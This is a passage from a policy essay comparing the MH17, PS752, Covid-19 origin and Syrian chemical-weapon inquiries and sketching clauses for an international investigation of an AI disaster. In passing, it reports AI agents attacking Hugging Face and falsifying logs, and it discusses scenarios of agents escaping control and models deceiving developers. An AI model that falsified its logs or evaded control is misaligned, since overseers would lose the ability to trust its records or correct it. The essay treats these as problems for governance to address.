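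Russia took part too. The Dutch Safety Board's *Appendix V Consultation Part A* prints Russian and Ukrainian objections to the draft next to the board's replies. For example, Ukraine wanted the report to describe Crimea as Ukrainian territory, but the board kept a neutral term.

As the evidence accumulated, Russian officials dropped their claim that a fighter jet had shot down the airliner and said a Buk missile had, but they still blamed Ukraine. In 2015, the Buk's state-owned manufacturer accepted that one of its missiles had hit the airliner but said it had come from an area under Ukrainian control. In September 2018, Russia claimed that serial numbers showed the missile had belonged to Ukraine, according to the title of an RT report listed in the International Court of Justice's *Volume VIII*, a collection of court exhibits.

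Police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine ran a separate joint criminal investigation, which traced the missile launcher to a brigade of the Russian army. Russia had vetoed a Security Council resolution in July 2015 that would have created an international tribunal, so the trial took place in a Dutch court. In November 2022 the court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian separatist of murder in absentia and acquitted another Russian. Russia did not hand over the men.

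The ICAO Council, a body of member governments, ruled in May 2025 that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under the Chicago Convention. Two months later, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for destroying the aircraft. Moscow rejected both decisions.

These inquiries answered the three questions of attribution years apart. Safety investigators identified the weapon in 2015, a criminal court convicted individuals in 2022, and international bodies ruled on the state's responsibility in 2025. Western governments that blamed the separatists in the first days were largely right, but they did so long before anyone could show it publicly. The advance agreement provided an acceptable investigator, access to the recorders and a common account of the physical facts, but it could not make Russia accept responsibility or hand over the people the court had convicted.

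### PS752, investigated by the country that fired

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. For three days Iranian officials blamed a technical fault. When Canada and the United States said their intelligence pointed to an Iranian missile, an Iranian government spokesman dismissed such reports as psychological warfare. On 11 January, Iran admitted that its forces had fired by mistake.

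Iran's denial collapsed much faster than Russia's had, but Annex 13 was only part of the reason. It entitled Ukraine to take part in the investigation as the country of registration, and Ukrainian experts reached Tehran within about a day. Foreign intelligence and videos of the missile strike also became public by then or soon afterwards. Iran controlled the crash site, so it could not plausibly say that somebody else's forces had fired from there, as Russia could in eastern Ukraine.

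Iran then led the investigation of what its own armed forces had done. It could not read the damaged recorders itself, and they did not reach the French laboratory until July. In its final report, published in March 2021 after 14 months, Iran explained that the operator of a misaligned air defence unit had mistaken the airliner for a threat. Canadian and Ukrainian officials objected that the report did not properly explain why this had happened or why Iran had left its airspace open.

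Other countries helped the investigation read the flight recorders, and they could criticise its official report. But the relevant military records stayed in Iran, so there was no independent account of senior Iranian commanders' decisions. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced ten members of the armed forces, but many of the victims' families regarded the proceedings as a sham. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice the same year.

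Ukraine was able to hand over its leading role in the MH17 investigation, but it had no power to make Iran do the same. An agreement that allows a suspect to delegate an investigation works only if the suspect chooses to delegate it. A stronger rule would require a government to step aside when its own forces may be responsible, although governments might be less willing to agree to it.

### What made refutation more likely

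Representatives of several countries saw the evidence, which made it harder for any one government to misrepresent it. This helped most when a country's public trusted one of the participating agencies. American voters who doubted Ethiopian investigators could consult the American board, which confirmed that MCAS had pushed the nose down. After MH17, Russians had no independent agency of their own to consult. Russia's representative in the Dutch inquiry worked for a state with an interest in the outcome.

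The ban on assigning blame probably made it easier for suspects and manufacturers to take part in the investigation. It also left open the politically important question of who fired the missile. A finding that a Buk missile brought down the plane can refute the story that a fighter jet did, but not the claim that Ukraine fired the missile.

Early facts also mattered, since none of the three final reports met the 12-month target. Using the decision model's earlier figures (p = 0.3, L = 30, G = 10), suppose that investigators have a 0.8 chance of refuting a false charge while it still matters if they publish basic facts within a month, but a 0.15 chance if they publish only a final report years later. The expected loss from accusing is 16.8 in the first case and about 3.2 in the second. With these invented numbers, accusing is worthwhile only if the facts come late.

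### What aviation has that AI lacks

International rules require airliners to carry standard recorders built to survive a crash. Missile fragments and damaged metal can corroborate the recordings or replace them. After AI agents cause harm, there may be no logs, or the agents may have falsified some of the logs, as they did in the Hugging Face case.

Investigators also know immediately who designed an airliner, since only a few companies build large ones. But some of the people who shaped an altered open-weights model may be anonymous, which makes it hard to name in advance the countries entitled to take part in the investigation.

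Aviation investigators have also worked together for decades, even when their governments are hostile to each other. In January 2020, days after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the American safety board appointed a representative to Iran's investigation of PS752. American and Chinese AI specialists don't routinely work together in this way.

ICAO has amended aviation's accident investigation rules 19 times, and has required states to have an independent investigation authority only since 2016, two years after MH17. From 26 November 2026, Annex 13 also covers certain remotely piloted aircraft, and investigators can demand the remote pilot station and records of its data link as well as the aircraft. This extends the rules to accidents in which the pilot and the crash may be in different countries. These aircraft still have approved designs or authorised operators,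 but an AI agent running on downloaded weights may have neither.

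## Covid-19 and chemical attacks in Syria, where inquiries needed consent

Existing rules determine who investigates an airliner crash. After the first outbreak of Covid-19 and after chemical attacks in Syria's civil war, however, governments had to agree on an inquiry while accusing one another. China helped write the terms of the inquiry into the pandemic's origins. For Syria, the United Nations created a body that could identify those responsible for the attacks, but Russia, the Syrian government's ally, ended it.

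### Blame for the pandemic in early 2020

The first known cases of Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. By March 2020, American and Chinese officials were each telling their own public that the other country was to blame.

On 12 March Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, wrote on Twitter that the US army might have brought the epidemic to Wuhan. He attached a video in which the head of an American health agency said that some people who had died of Covid-19 might not have been tested. American military personnel had competed in a sports event in Wuhan the previous October. *Virality Project (China)*, from Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute, calls the speculation unfounded. On 13 March Zhao urged his more than 287,000 followers to share the claim from a conspiracy website based in Canada, the South China Morning Post reported.

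President Trump called the outbreak a "foreign virus" in a national address that week. But that Friday he praised Beijing for sharing data and said the Chinese officials' claims did not reflect his conversations with President Xi Jinping, according to *US-China tensions intensify*, from Australia's ABC News. Neither government committed itself to a firm accusation. Zhao wrote "might", and Trump described where the virus came from without accusing anyone of a deliberate act.

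Isenstadt (2020) reported on a memo, leaked in April, that the committee that runs Republican campaigns for the US Senate had sent to candidates. The 57-page memo on the virus advised them to attack China aggressively, and explained how to tie Democratic opponents to the Chinese government and how to answer accusations of racism. Trump's campaign was furious about the memo, which included the line "Don't defend Trump, other than the China Travel Ban — attack China" (Political Wire, *Trump Campaign Lashes Out at 'Don't Defend Trump' Memo*, 2020).

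Bleeding Heartland (2020), an Iowa political blog, reported that the state's Republican senator Joni Ernst, then up for re-election, had posted a message worded much like the memo. She said that China had covered up the virus and that America needed to hold it accountable.

The memo shows that professionals expected that blaming a foreign country would help candidates who would otherwise have to defend the government's record. It also shows that an incumbent's allies may have different interests from the incumbent's, since blaming China let senators avoid talking about the president. It does not show that the advice worked, and an experiment by Porumbescu and colleagues two months later suggests that the phrase "Chinese virus" could increase blame for Trump. The Democrats' Senate campaign committee used the leaked memo against its opponents, saying that they were attacking China because they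 could not defend their own records (DSCC).

An inquiry could hardly have deterred anyone running for the Senate in 2020, because the first international report on the virus's origin came out in March 2021, four months after the election. In the decision model, the chance of refutation (r) was close to zero for these candidates, whether or not their charges were true.

### What the World Health Assembly asked for

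A sample speech in the memo, reposted in Transcend Media Service's *Republican Party’s Corona Big Book*, called for an investigation into how China had hidden the pandemic. It then proposed sanctions without waiting for the findings. Beijing therefore had some reason to see demands for an inquiry as part of a campaign against it, though it also had its own reasons to avoid one.

The World Health Assembly, where World Health Organization (WHO) member states meet, adopted a resolution by consensus on 19 May 2020, with more than 130 countries co-sponsoring it, according to PAHO's *Historic health assembly ends with global commitment to COVID-19 response* (2020). China also supported it. Devex reported that Xi had backed a comprehensive review, provided it waited until the pandemic was under control.

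The resolution, printed in WHO's *Seventy-third World Health Assembly*, called for an "impartial, independent and comprehensive evaluation" of the international health response that WHO had coordinated, to begin "at the earliest appropriate moment". A separate paragraph asked WHO to work with countries to identify the animal source of the virus and how it had reached people, including through "scientific and collaborative field missions". Only the paragraph about the response used the word "independent". The paragraph about the origin assumed an animal source and did not oblige any country to admit investigators or hand over records.

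This wording made consensus possible, but it left nearly all the important terms to later negotiation. The resolution named no investigators and set no deadline for either inquiry, apart from a progress report due at the next year's Assembly.

Evaluating the response was easier than searching for the virus's origin, because much of the evidence was public. WHO's director-general set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response to carry out the evaluation, and the panel published its main report in May 2021. In a progress report in January 2021, it had said that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January 2020, and it had criticised many other governments for reacting slowly. These findings were more relevant to the memo's charge of a cover-up than anything the search for the origin produced.

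### Terms agreed with the country under suspicion

WHO and China took until 31 July 2020 to agree on terms for the work in China. Under the terms, set out in a document marked "final draft" (WHO, 2020), international and Chinese scientists would work as one team, whose final membership "should be agreed by both China and WHO". Healthcare Purchasing News' *WHO calls for further studies, data on origin of SARS-CoV-2 virus* adds that WHO was to select the international scientists, so China may have had less influence over the membership than the terms imply.

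The first phase consisted of studies in Wuhan. The team would look for earlier cases in hospital records, examine trends in illness and deaths, interview the first known patients, test stored blood and sewage, and trace the animals sold at the Huanan market, where many early patients had worked or shopped. Under the terms, the team would not exclude any hypothesis. But no first-phase study covered the city's laboratories, although the team might test stored blood from laboratory workers. The international team would build on work already done in China and visit "at an appropriate time".

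The team's visit ran from 14 January to 10 February 2021, more than a year after the authorities had closed the market. In WHO's *Press briefing by the international team* (2021), Thea Fischer, who helped lead the work on human cases, said the scientists had spent 28 days in China but only 14 working together in person. The team leader, Peter Ben Embarek, said they had received some raw data, along with processed data and the results of analyses Chinese scientists had already done.

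The joint team still reviewed 174 cases from December 2019, mapped the stalls in the market and traced some suppliers back to farms in other provinces. Chinese researchers had screened the records of more than 76,000 people with fever or respiratory illness and found no earlier cases of Covid-19. The joint team recommended reviewing those records again.

The published report ranked four ways the virus could have reached people. It rated direct spread from an animal "possible-to-likely" (Zarocostas, *The Lancet*), spread through a second animal species even more likely, and a laboratory accident extremely unlikely. Ben Embarek told reporters that the team had debated the ratings until everyone agreed (Health Policy Watch). Half the experts worked in China, whose laboratories were under suspicion, so a consensus rating could not easily persuade people who already distrusted the country.

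WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, weakened the finding on the day of publication. He said team members had told him of "difficulties they encountered in accessing raw data" (McGregor, 2021, *WHO says its own report on COVID origin is inadequate*), and that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation. The United States, the European Union and other Western governments called on China to give independent experts full access, according to the Inquirer's *Data withheld from team probing COVID-19 origins in China* (2021). A scientist from the international team complained anonymously to China Daily, a state newspaper, about Tedros's remarks.

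In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase of the inquiry that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan. The 2020 terms had left the second phase to be worked out later, so China could refuse it without breaking an agreement.

### What the advisory group could not settle

WHO then set up a standing group of 27 scientists to advise it on the origins of new pathogens, including this one. They met 52 times. Their report, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), appeared in June 2025, about five and a half years after the first reported cases. It reached a different conclusion on each of four hypotheses:

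- **Natural spread from animals** has the best support in the available scientific data, but the group could not say when, where or how it happened.
- **An accident during research** could be neither ruled out nor proven, because the group lacked the information to assess it.
- **Arrival on frozen products** had gained no further supporting evidence since the group's first report in 2022.
- **Deliberate manipulation followed by a laboratory accident** had no scientific evidence that favoured it over natural evolution.

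WHO (2025) lists what China had not provided, including hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. Chinese scientists did follow one of the joint team's recommendations. They tested 43,850 samples of donated blood from before 2020 and reported no antibodies to the virus.

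Other governments besides China also withheld evidence. The group had no raw data from any source, and WHO had also sent requests to Germany and the United States. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* quotes Tedros as saying that WHO had asked for other governments' intelligence reports on the origin but had not seen them or the data behind them. A government that bases an accusation on secret evidence can therefore also prevent an inquiry from testing it.

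Four members asked WHO not to list them as authors: those from China, Russia and Cambodia, and Carlos Morel, who resigned two weeks before publication. The report does not explain why. In an article for *Nature*, excerpted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, the other 23 wrote that the "politicization and speculation" showed no sign of abating.

The inquiries did not bring the American government to a common view either. In a 2023 US intelligence review, summarised in WHO's report, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident, and the CIA and one other agency could not decide. In January 2025 the CIA said it leaned towards a research-related origin, with low confidence.

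### A body with power to name the guilty

The first international investigators in Syria could establish only whether somebody had used a chemical weapon, not who had used it. They were part of a fact-finding mission sent in 2014 by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons.

On 7 August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2235, which created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW. The mechanism had a one-year mandate to identify, as far as feasible, the people, groups or governments responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

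Russia, Syria's ally, could have vetoed the resolution but voted for it. In 2016 the Mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks with chlorine or a similar chemical, and the Islamic State group for one with mustard gas. Russia criticised the findings against Damascus, but that November it joined another unanimous vote to extend the mandate for a year.

On 4 April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town. The United States blamed the Syrian government and fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the attack, long before any investigators had reported. Syria denied responsibility, and Russia said Syrian aircraft had hit a rebel store of chemicals.

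The Mechanism reported on 26 October that it was confident the Syrian government had released the sarin. It relied on the crater, videos, witnesses, the movements of Syrian aircraft and the sarin's chemistry, which suggested it was made with an ingredient from the government's original stockpile. As with the anthrax flask, this chemical match alone could not show who had used the material.

Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the town and that people in rebel territory had collected many of the samples. These were real weaknesses. The Mechanism had judged a visit too dangerous. It also acknowledged that some hospital records gave admission times earlier than the attack. But samples that the Syrian government itself supplied also contained sarin, so the objection did not overturn the main finding.

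### Three vetoes in a month

The Mechanism's mandate was due to expire in November 2017. On 24 October, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed an extension, arguing that the Council should read the findings first. After reading them, Russia vetoed another extension on 16 November and one of just 30 days the next day. Of the Council's 15 members, 11 supported an extension in each of the first two votes and 12 in the third.

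A rival Russian draft would have continued the Mechanism but required it to set aside its finding on Khan Shaykhun and investigate again at the site. The draft won only four votes, and the Mechanism closed.

The investigators' mandate would end unless the Security Council renewed it. As a permanent member, Russia could veto renewal without persuading a majority that the investigators were wrong.

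In June 2018, supporters of a new inquiry went to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. A special conference of the member states voted by 82 to 24, above the required two-thirds majority, to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted against, and argued that only the Security Council could assign such responsibility. The new Investigation and Identification Team started work in 2019. These are its first four reports:

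| Report | Attack | Whom it named | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Three attacks at Ltamenah with sarin or chlorine, March 2017 | Syrian air force | 3 years |
| April 2021 | Chlorine at Saraqib, February 2018 | Syrian air force | 3 years, 2 months |
| January 2023 | Chlorine at Douma, April 2018 | Syrian air force | 4 years, 9 months |
| February 2024 | Mustard gas at Marea, September 2015 | Islamic State | 8 years, 5 months |

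The team asked whether there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that somebody was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court would use. Syria refused to cooperate, so the team relied on samples, satellite images, munition remnants and witnesses it could reach outside Syria.

### The inquiries compared

| | WHO's work on the origin of Covid-19 | Joint Investigative Mechanism | OPCW team |
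|---|---|---|---|
| Who could block the start? | China, by refusing entry | Any permanent member of the Security Council | More than a third of the states voting |
| Who controlled the evidence? | Mostly Chinese institutions | The Syrian government, rebels, and witnesses outside Syria | The same, but the government refused to help |
| Could it name a culprit? | It had no mandate to | Yes, including a government | Yes, including a government |
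| How long did it take? | 15 months to the joint report, five and a half years to the second | Under seven months for Khan Shaykhun | Three years or more |
| Did anyone change their mind? | No government clearly did | Russia and Syria did not | Syria did, after its government fell |

The last row is hard to judge because nobody measured opinion in Russia, China or Syria before and after the reports. In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights in the organisation. This suggests many governments accepted the findings, though most had probably distrusted the Syrian government already.

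President Bashar al-Assad's government denied using chemical weapons until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. In March 2025 the new foreign minister promised the OPCW that Syria would destroy what remained of Assad's chemical weapons. The new leaders had fought Assad and gained from blaming him, so their promise doesn't show that evidence can persuade an accused government. But they and any future court could use the inquiries' reports as a record of the attacks.

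The Mechanism's speed is important even though it was short-lived. It identified a culprit within seven months, during a war and without visiting the town. The OPCW team took years to investigate attacks from the same period, partly because the vetoes had closed the Mechanism and the team had to start again.

The Syria investigators also had an advantage over WHO because rebels held the towns, so people could carry soil, metal and testimony out of the Syrian government's reach. In Wuhan, one state held nearly all the useful records. An AI inquiry could face the same problem if the developer withheld its logs, since Hugging Face could not tell from its own records whose agents had attacked it.

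### Faults an AI inquiry must avoid

The most damaging fault in the Syria inquiry was that its mandate lapsed unless every permanent member agreed to renew it. An AI inquiry on the same terms would be weakest just after it had found against an ally of a state that could block its renewal. Under the opposite rule, an inquiry would continue until it reported unless a majority voted to stop it. That rule would have kept the Mechanism running in 2017.

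A second danger is that evidence goes unprotected while diplomats negotiate. Nearly eight months passed between the World Health Assembly's resolution and the team's arrival in Wuhan. An AI company may routinely delete logs much sooner than that, with no intention of hiding them. Governments could agree that records must be preserved without first settling the harder question of who may read them.

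The Covid-19 terms also left out the laboratories, which investigators would have to examine to test one of the main hypotheses, that the virus leaked from one. Without that access, a team can neither implicate a laboratory nor clear it. If the virus did come from an animal, China's refusal to share laboratory records has prolonged an accusation that the records might have helped to refute. An AI inquiry that could examine the victims' computers but not the suspected developer's would have the same defect.

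Requiring consensus on joint findings is also risky because the accused side can bargain over the wording, and the accuser can dismiss an honest result as a compromise. Separate opinions would be safer, as long as the investigators publish them with the evidence. Any government that accuses another should have to show the investigators its evidence, at least in confidence.

### What a rival may demand in return

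Some apparent faults in an inquiry may be necessary to reach an agreement. China would be unlikely to admit investigators to its AI companies unless the team included Chinese experts and China had some say in choosing the foreign members. The United States would probably ask for the same terms. The joint study of Covid-19 still had some value despite its shared membership, which gave foreign scientists access to people and places they would not otherwise have reached.

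Rivals may also refuse to let investigators name a guilty state. An inquiry with that limit could still refute some false charges, as the MH17 safety investigation did. If investigators showed that the agents in RAND's Los Angeles scenario had escaped from an American laboratory, for example, an American president would find it much harder to blame China. Such an inquiry would be less useful after a deliberate attack, when the dispute is over who gave the order.

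It is less clear whether an inquiry needs a short mandate to win consent. In 2015 Russia voted for a body that could name governments as responsible, perhaps partly because it could close that body later. It might have vetoed a permanent one. If so, the Security Council could only have set up an inquiry that Russia could end, and that inquiry produced findings before it closed. Majority voting, as at the OPCW, avoids a veto but would work poorly for AI. If the United States or China refused to take part, other countries could outvote it but would still have no way to get its companies' records.

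Access to the suspect's evidence is the concession investigators need most and the hardest to obtain after a disaster. According to WHO's summary, the 2021 American intelligence assessment attributed China's conduct partly to its government's own uncertainty about where an investigation might lead, and partly to frustration that other countries were using the issue to put pressure on it. A government in that position may prefer lasting doubt to a finding against it. Before a disaster, neither Washington nor Beijing would know whose system would fail, so each would have more reason to accept rules that could later clear it.

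## What an agreed investigation of an AI disaster would contain

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to tell each other about AI incidents, and Europe, California and New York had passed laws requiring developers to report them. Under these arrangements officials receive information, but nobody has to give the public an account of a disaster by a set date.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

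The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the US and Chinese governments agreed during President Trump's visit to China in May 2026 to hold formal talks on AI. In Manhattan on 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out the dispute over chip exports.

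On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day in almost the same words but kept the term AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the talks. China's commerce ministry said they had held one session and would hold another before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

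Neither announcement defined an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. In early October, the United States was still planning to propose an emergency notification system (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). As late as 11 November, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) said that talks in Shenzhen would create the alert channel. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI (Global Times, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*). Accounts of the meeting do not make clear whether the channel now works.

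Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made by AI. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

In the same interview, Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, was already blaming Chinese models for attacks in general. He told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Taken literally, this is false. The hackers whom Anthropic labelled GTG-1002 used Claude, and OpenAI has admitted that its own agents attacked Hugging Face.

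The channel could still help in an emergency. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent wants to discuss uncontrollable AI agents, the emergency players faced in the second turn of RAND's Los Angeles exercise. A private message from Beijing might change a president's estimate of China's guilt, but it would do little to refute a public accusation, because American voters would not see it and would have little reason to believe it if they did.

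### What companies have to report

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the reporting laws. The table adds the US–China channel and two company pledges. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

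| Arrangement | What it covers | Who receives the information | What a foreign government learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | "AI incidents", with no published definition | The other government | Whatever the sender chooses to tell it |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | National regulators in the EU, within 2 to 15 days | Nothing, unless an EU authority passes it on |
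| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", most of which require actual harm | The state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Nothing, unless an American authority passes it on |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents as SB 53 | New York's authorities | Nothing, unless an American authority passes it on |
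| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Whatever the evaluators may examine | The company, and others if it agrees | Nothing guaranteed |

Some of these rules are not yet in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement may also delay the reports.

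The Medicare breach shows the gaps in these laws. SB 53's category for loss of control would not have applied, because the breach injured nobody. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, if this greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. Even if that category had applied, OpenAI would have reported the breach to California officials, and the law did not require them to tell the Australian government.

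Outside evaluators who already work inside a company could begin on the day of a disaster, whereas METR and Redwood had to wait for OpenAI to invite them. But a company can withdraw a pledge and decide what the evaluators may publish.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Reporting laws also have to define which incidents are serious enough. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them roughly in this order:

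1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does the incident fall in a field that the rules exclude, such as military use?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones?
5. How severe is the harm?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
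7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a danger elsewhere?

A yes to the third question is enough to escalate the incident, even if nobody has yet suffered harm.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five met the criteria for international coordination: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two warranted only an alert. In one of these, an AI agent had publicly attacked a programmer who rejected its code, and nobody had identified the agent's operator or model. The other three were screened out: an alleged ricin plot in India, Israel's use of AI to select targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

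The researchers deliberately left the attacker's intent out of their criteria because officials rarely know it at the start. International health rules likewise require a country to report a dangerous outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. This approach would help after an ambiguous AI catastrophe because governments could start an inquiry without first agreeing on whether anybody had attacked them.

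The first criterion is a bigger problem because it could exclude a disaster in which AI's role is disputed. It excluded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The criteria let assessors record how confident they are, so a rule could accept a reasonable suspicion of AI involvement.

Gomez and colleagues also found that the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require companies to report only after harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury (Gomez and colleagues add property damage). But a developer may detect the theft and never see the harm, because it happens on somebody else's computers. Health rules avoid this problem by requiring governments to report even a single case of smallpox. If a foreign group had stolen an American model months before a disaster, an early report of the theft would help investigators judge whether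 the thieves or the developer had been running the model.

The researchers tested criteria they had written themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the incidents differently. No officials used the criteria under pressure. The gap in the laws is better established because anyone can check the wording.

### Preparing for the weeks after a disaster

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that a crisis could make international agreement on AI possible. According to the paper, Washington currently has little reason to constrain its own industry, and Beijing cannot accept outsiders examining confidential weights and training methods. A disaster can make doing nothing more damaging and weaken those who would block an agreement. This opportunity passes quickly,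 so governments need to prepare most of the agreement in advance.

This conclusion comes from three earlier crises. In the 2008 financial crisis, the major economies all suffered at once, understood how the damage was spreading and already had central banks and the G20 to respond. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It led to reforms in Britain, where a new cyber security centre had the expertise to coordinate the response. It led to few international rules because no international body had authority over the problem. Covid-19 was far worse than either crisis and still produced few lasting international arrangements.

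Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend preparing three things:

- **Treaties.** Governments would draft agreements in advance and adopt the relevant parts after a crisis. American officials had a full draft on hydrofluorocarbons years before countries agreed to phase them down in 2016.
- **Technical authority.** National AI safety institutes would receive formal powers to respond to a crisis, with conditions fixed beforehand for using them.
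- **Public explanation.** Governments would practise explaining a crisis as a shared danger, and would investigate and attribute it jointly.

According to the paper, explaining a disaster poorly to the public can cause panic and misattribution. Based on its interpretation of Covid-19, cooperation after a crisis is least likely when the origin is disputed, experts have become political targets, and people can blame a particular party.

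An ambiguous AI catastrophe would probably have all three features, which weakens the hopeful part of the argument. A disaster might not make governments willing to cooperate until they agreed on roughly what had happened, so a prepared treaty would be of little use without a prepared investigation. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from three crises that the researchers chose partly for their variety, and the 2008 crash differed from Covid-19 in many ways besides the clarity of its cause.

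The plan for joint attribution relies mainly on allies. An allied team could refute a false American charge, since many Americans would take a British or Japanese finding more seriously than a Chinese denial. But allied investigators could not demand records held in China, and their governments might hesitate to contradict an American president just after Americans had died.

### The clauses

The nine clauses below combine these proposals with lessons from the earlier cases. They are an original sketch, and every number in them is a suggestion. In the decision model, each clause should lower G (the gain from accusing now), raise r (the chance of a credible refutation), or raise L (the loss from being refuted). Better evidence will also raise or lower p, the leader's estimate of guilt, depending on the facts.

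An inquiry would begin automatically when investigators had reason to suspect that an AI system had contributed to ten or more deaths, or had cut off an essential service in two countries for more than a day. It would also begin if anyone had died and a minister publicly accused a foreign government or company. Theft of a frontier model's weights, or loss of control over the model, would trigger only the preservation of evidence.

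Ten deaths is a low threshold by current standards. One of SB 53's thresholds is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, which the 26 deaths in RAND's scenario would not meet. However, another category covers a loss of control that kills anyone. Starting the inquiry automatically lowers G a little, because a president who waits for it is following a rule rather than making a concession to China. It also raises r by saving the weeks that governments would otherwise spend negotiating.

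**Named investigators** would come from a standing list of about 40 specialists, a third of them American, a third Chinese and a third from other countries. Each government could strike names from the list once a year, but not after a disaster. The chair would be neither American nor Chinese. Employees of the suspected developer could explain the system to the team but could not join it, since the FBI once took advice and samples from the scientist it later suspected of mailing anthrax. This clause raises r because Americans would find it harder to dismiss a finding that cleared China if five American specialists had signed it.

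**The rights of each state** would depend on its part in the disaster.

| State | What it could do | What it would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm happened | See all the evidence and comment on drafts | Access to the damaged systems |
| Where the developer or host is based | Send an observer, with company engineers as advisers | Orders that make its companies keep and produce records |
| Publicly accused of responsibility | See the evidence against it and publish an answer | Records that bear on the same accusation |
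| Making the accusation | Submit evidence openly or under seal | That evidence, within five days |

Annex 13 gives similar rights to the countries connected with an aircraft, but it has no category for an accused country. The accuser's duty mainly raises L. If a government accused China and submitted nothing, the investigators would publish that fact, and the government's opponents could use it at once. The accused country's right to answer raises r, but only if it also opens its records.

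Developers, cloud companies, resellers and platforms that distribute models would have to start preserving logs and weights within 24 hours. They would have to stop deleting relevant records, keep an exact copy of the model, and give investigators a digital fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint would not reveal the file's contents, but investigators could use it to detect any later change.

Companies would also need to keep records of what their agents do, even when no one suspects a problem. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened. A company that deleted its logs after a month would have had no record of the breach by then, so six months is a safer minimum. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging raises privacy concerns, so the rule could cover agents that act on outside systems and leave out ordinary conversations. Preservation raises r more than any other clause,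 because investigators can't refute a claim if the records needed to test it no longer exist.

**Sealed handling of secrets** would let investigators use secret evidence without taking copies. A model's weights would stay on the developer's computers, and the team could run agreed tests in a room there. A smaller panel, acceptable to both governments, would read intelligence reports and state only whether they supported the accusation, contradicted it or did neither. If anyone removed material from the public report, the investigators would say whether the omission affected their conclusions, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. These rules would raise r, but by less than open evidence would, because the public would have to trust the panel.

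Investigators would publish **a first factual statement** on the seventh day and a fuller one on the thirtieth, even if they had learned almost nothing. The statements would address separately which system caused the harm, who ran it, and whether any evidence connects a state to it. "We do not know" would be an acceptable answer to any of these questions.

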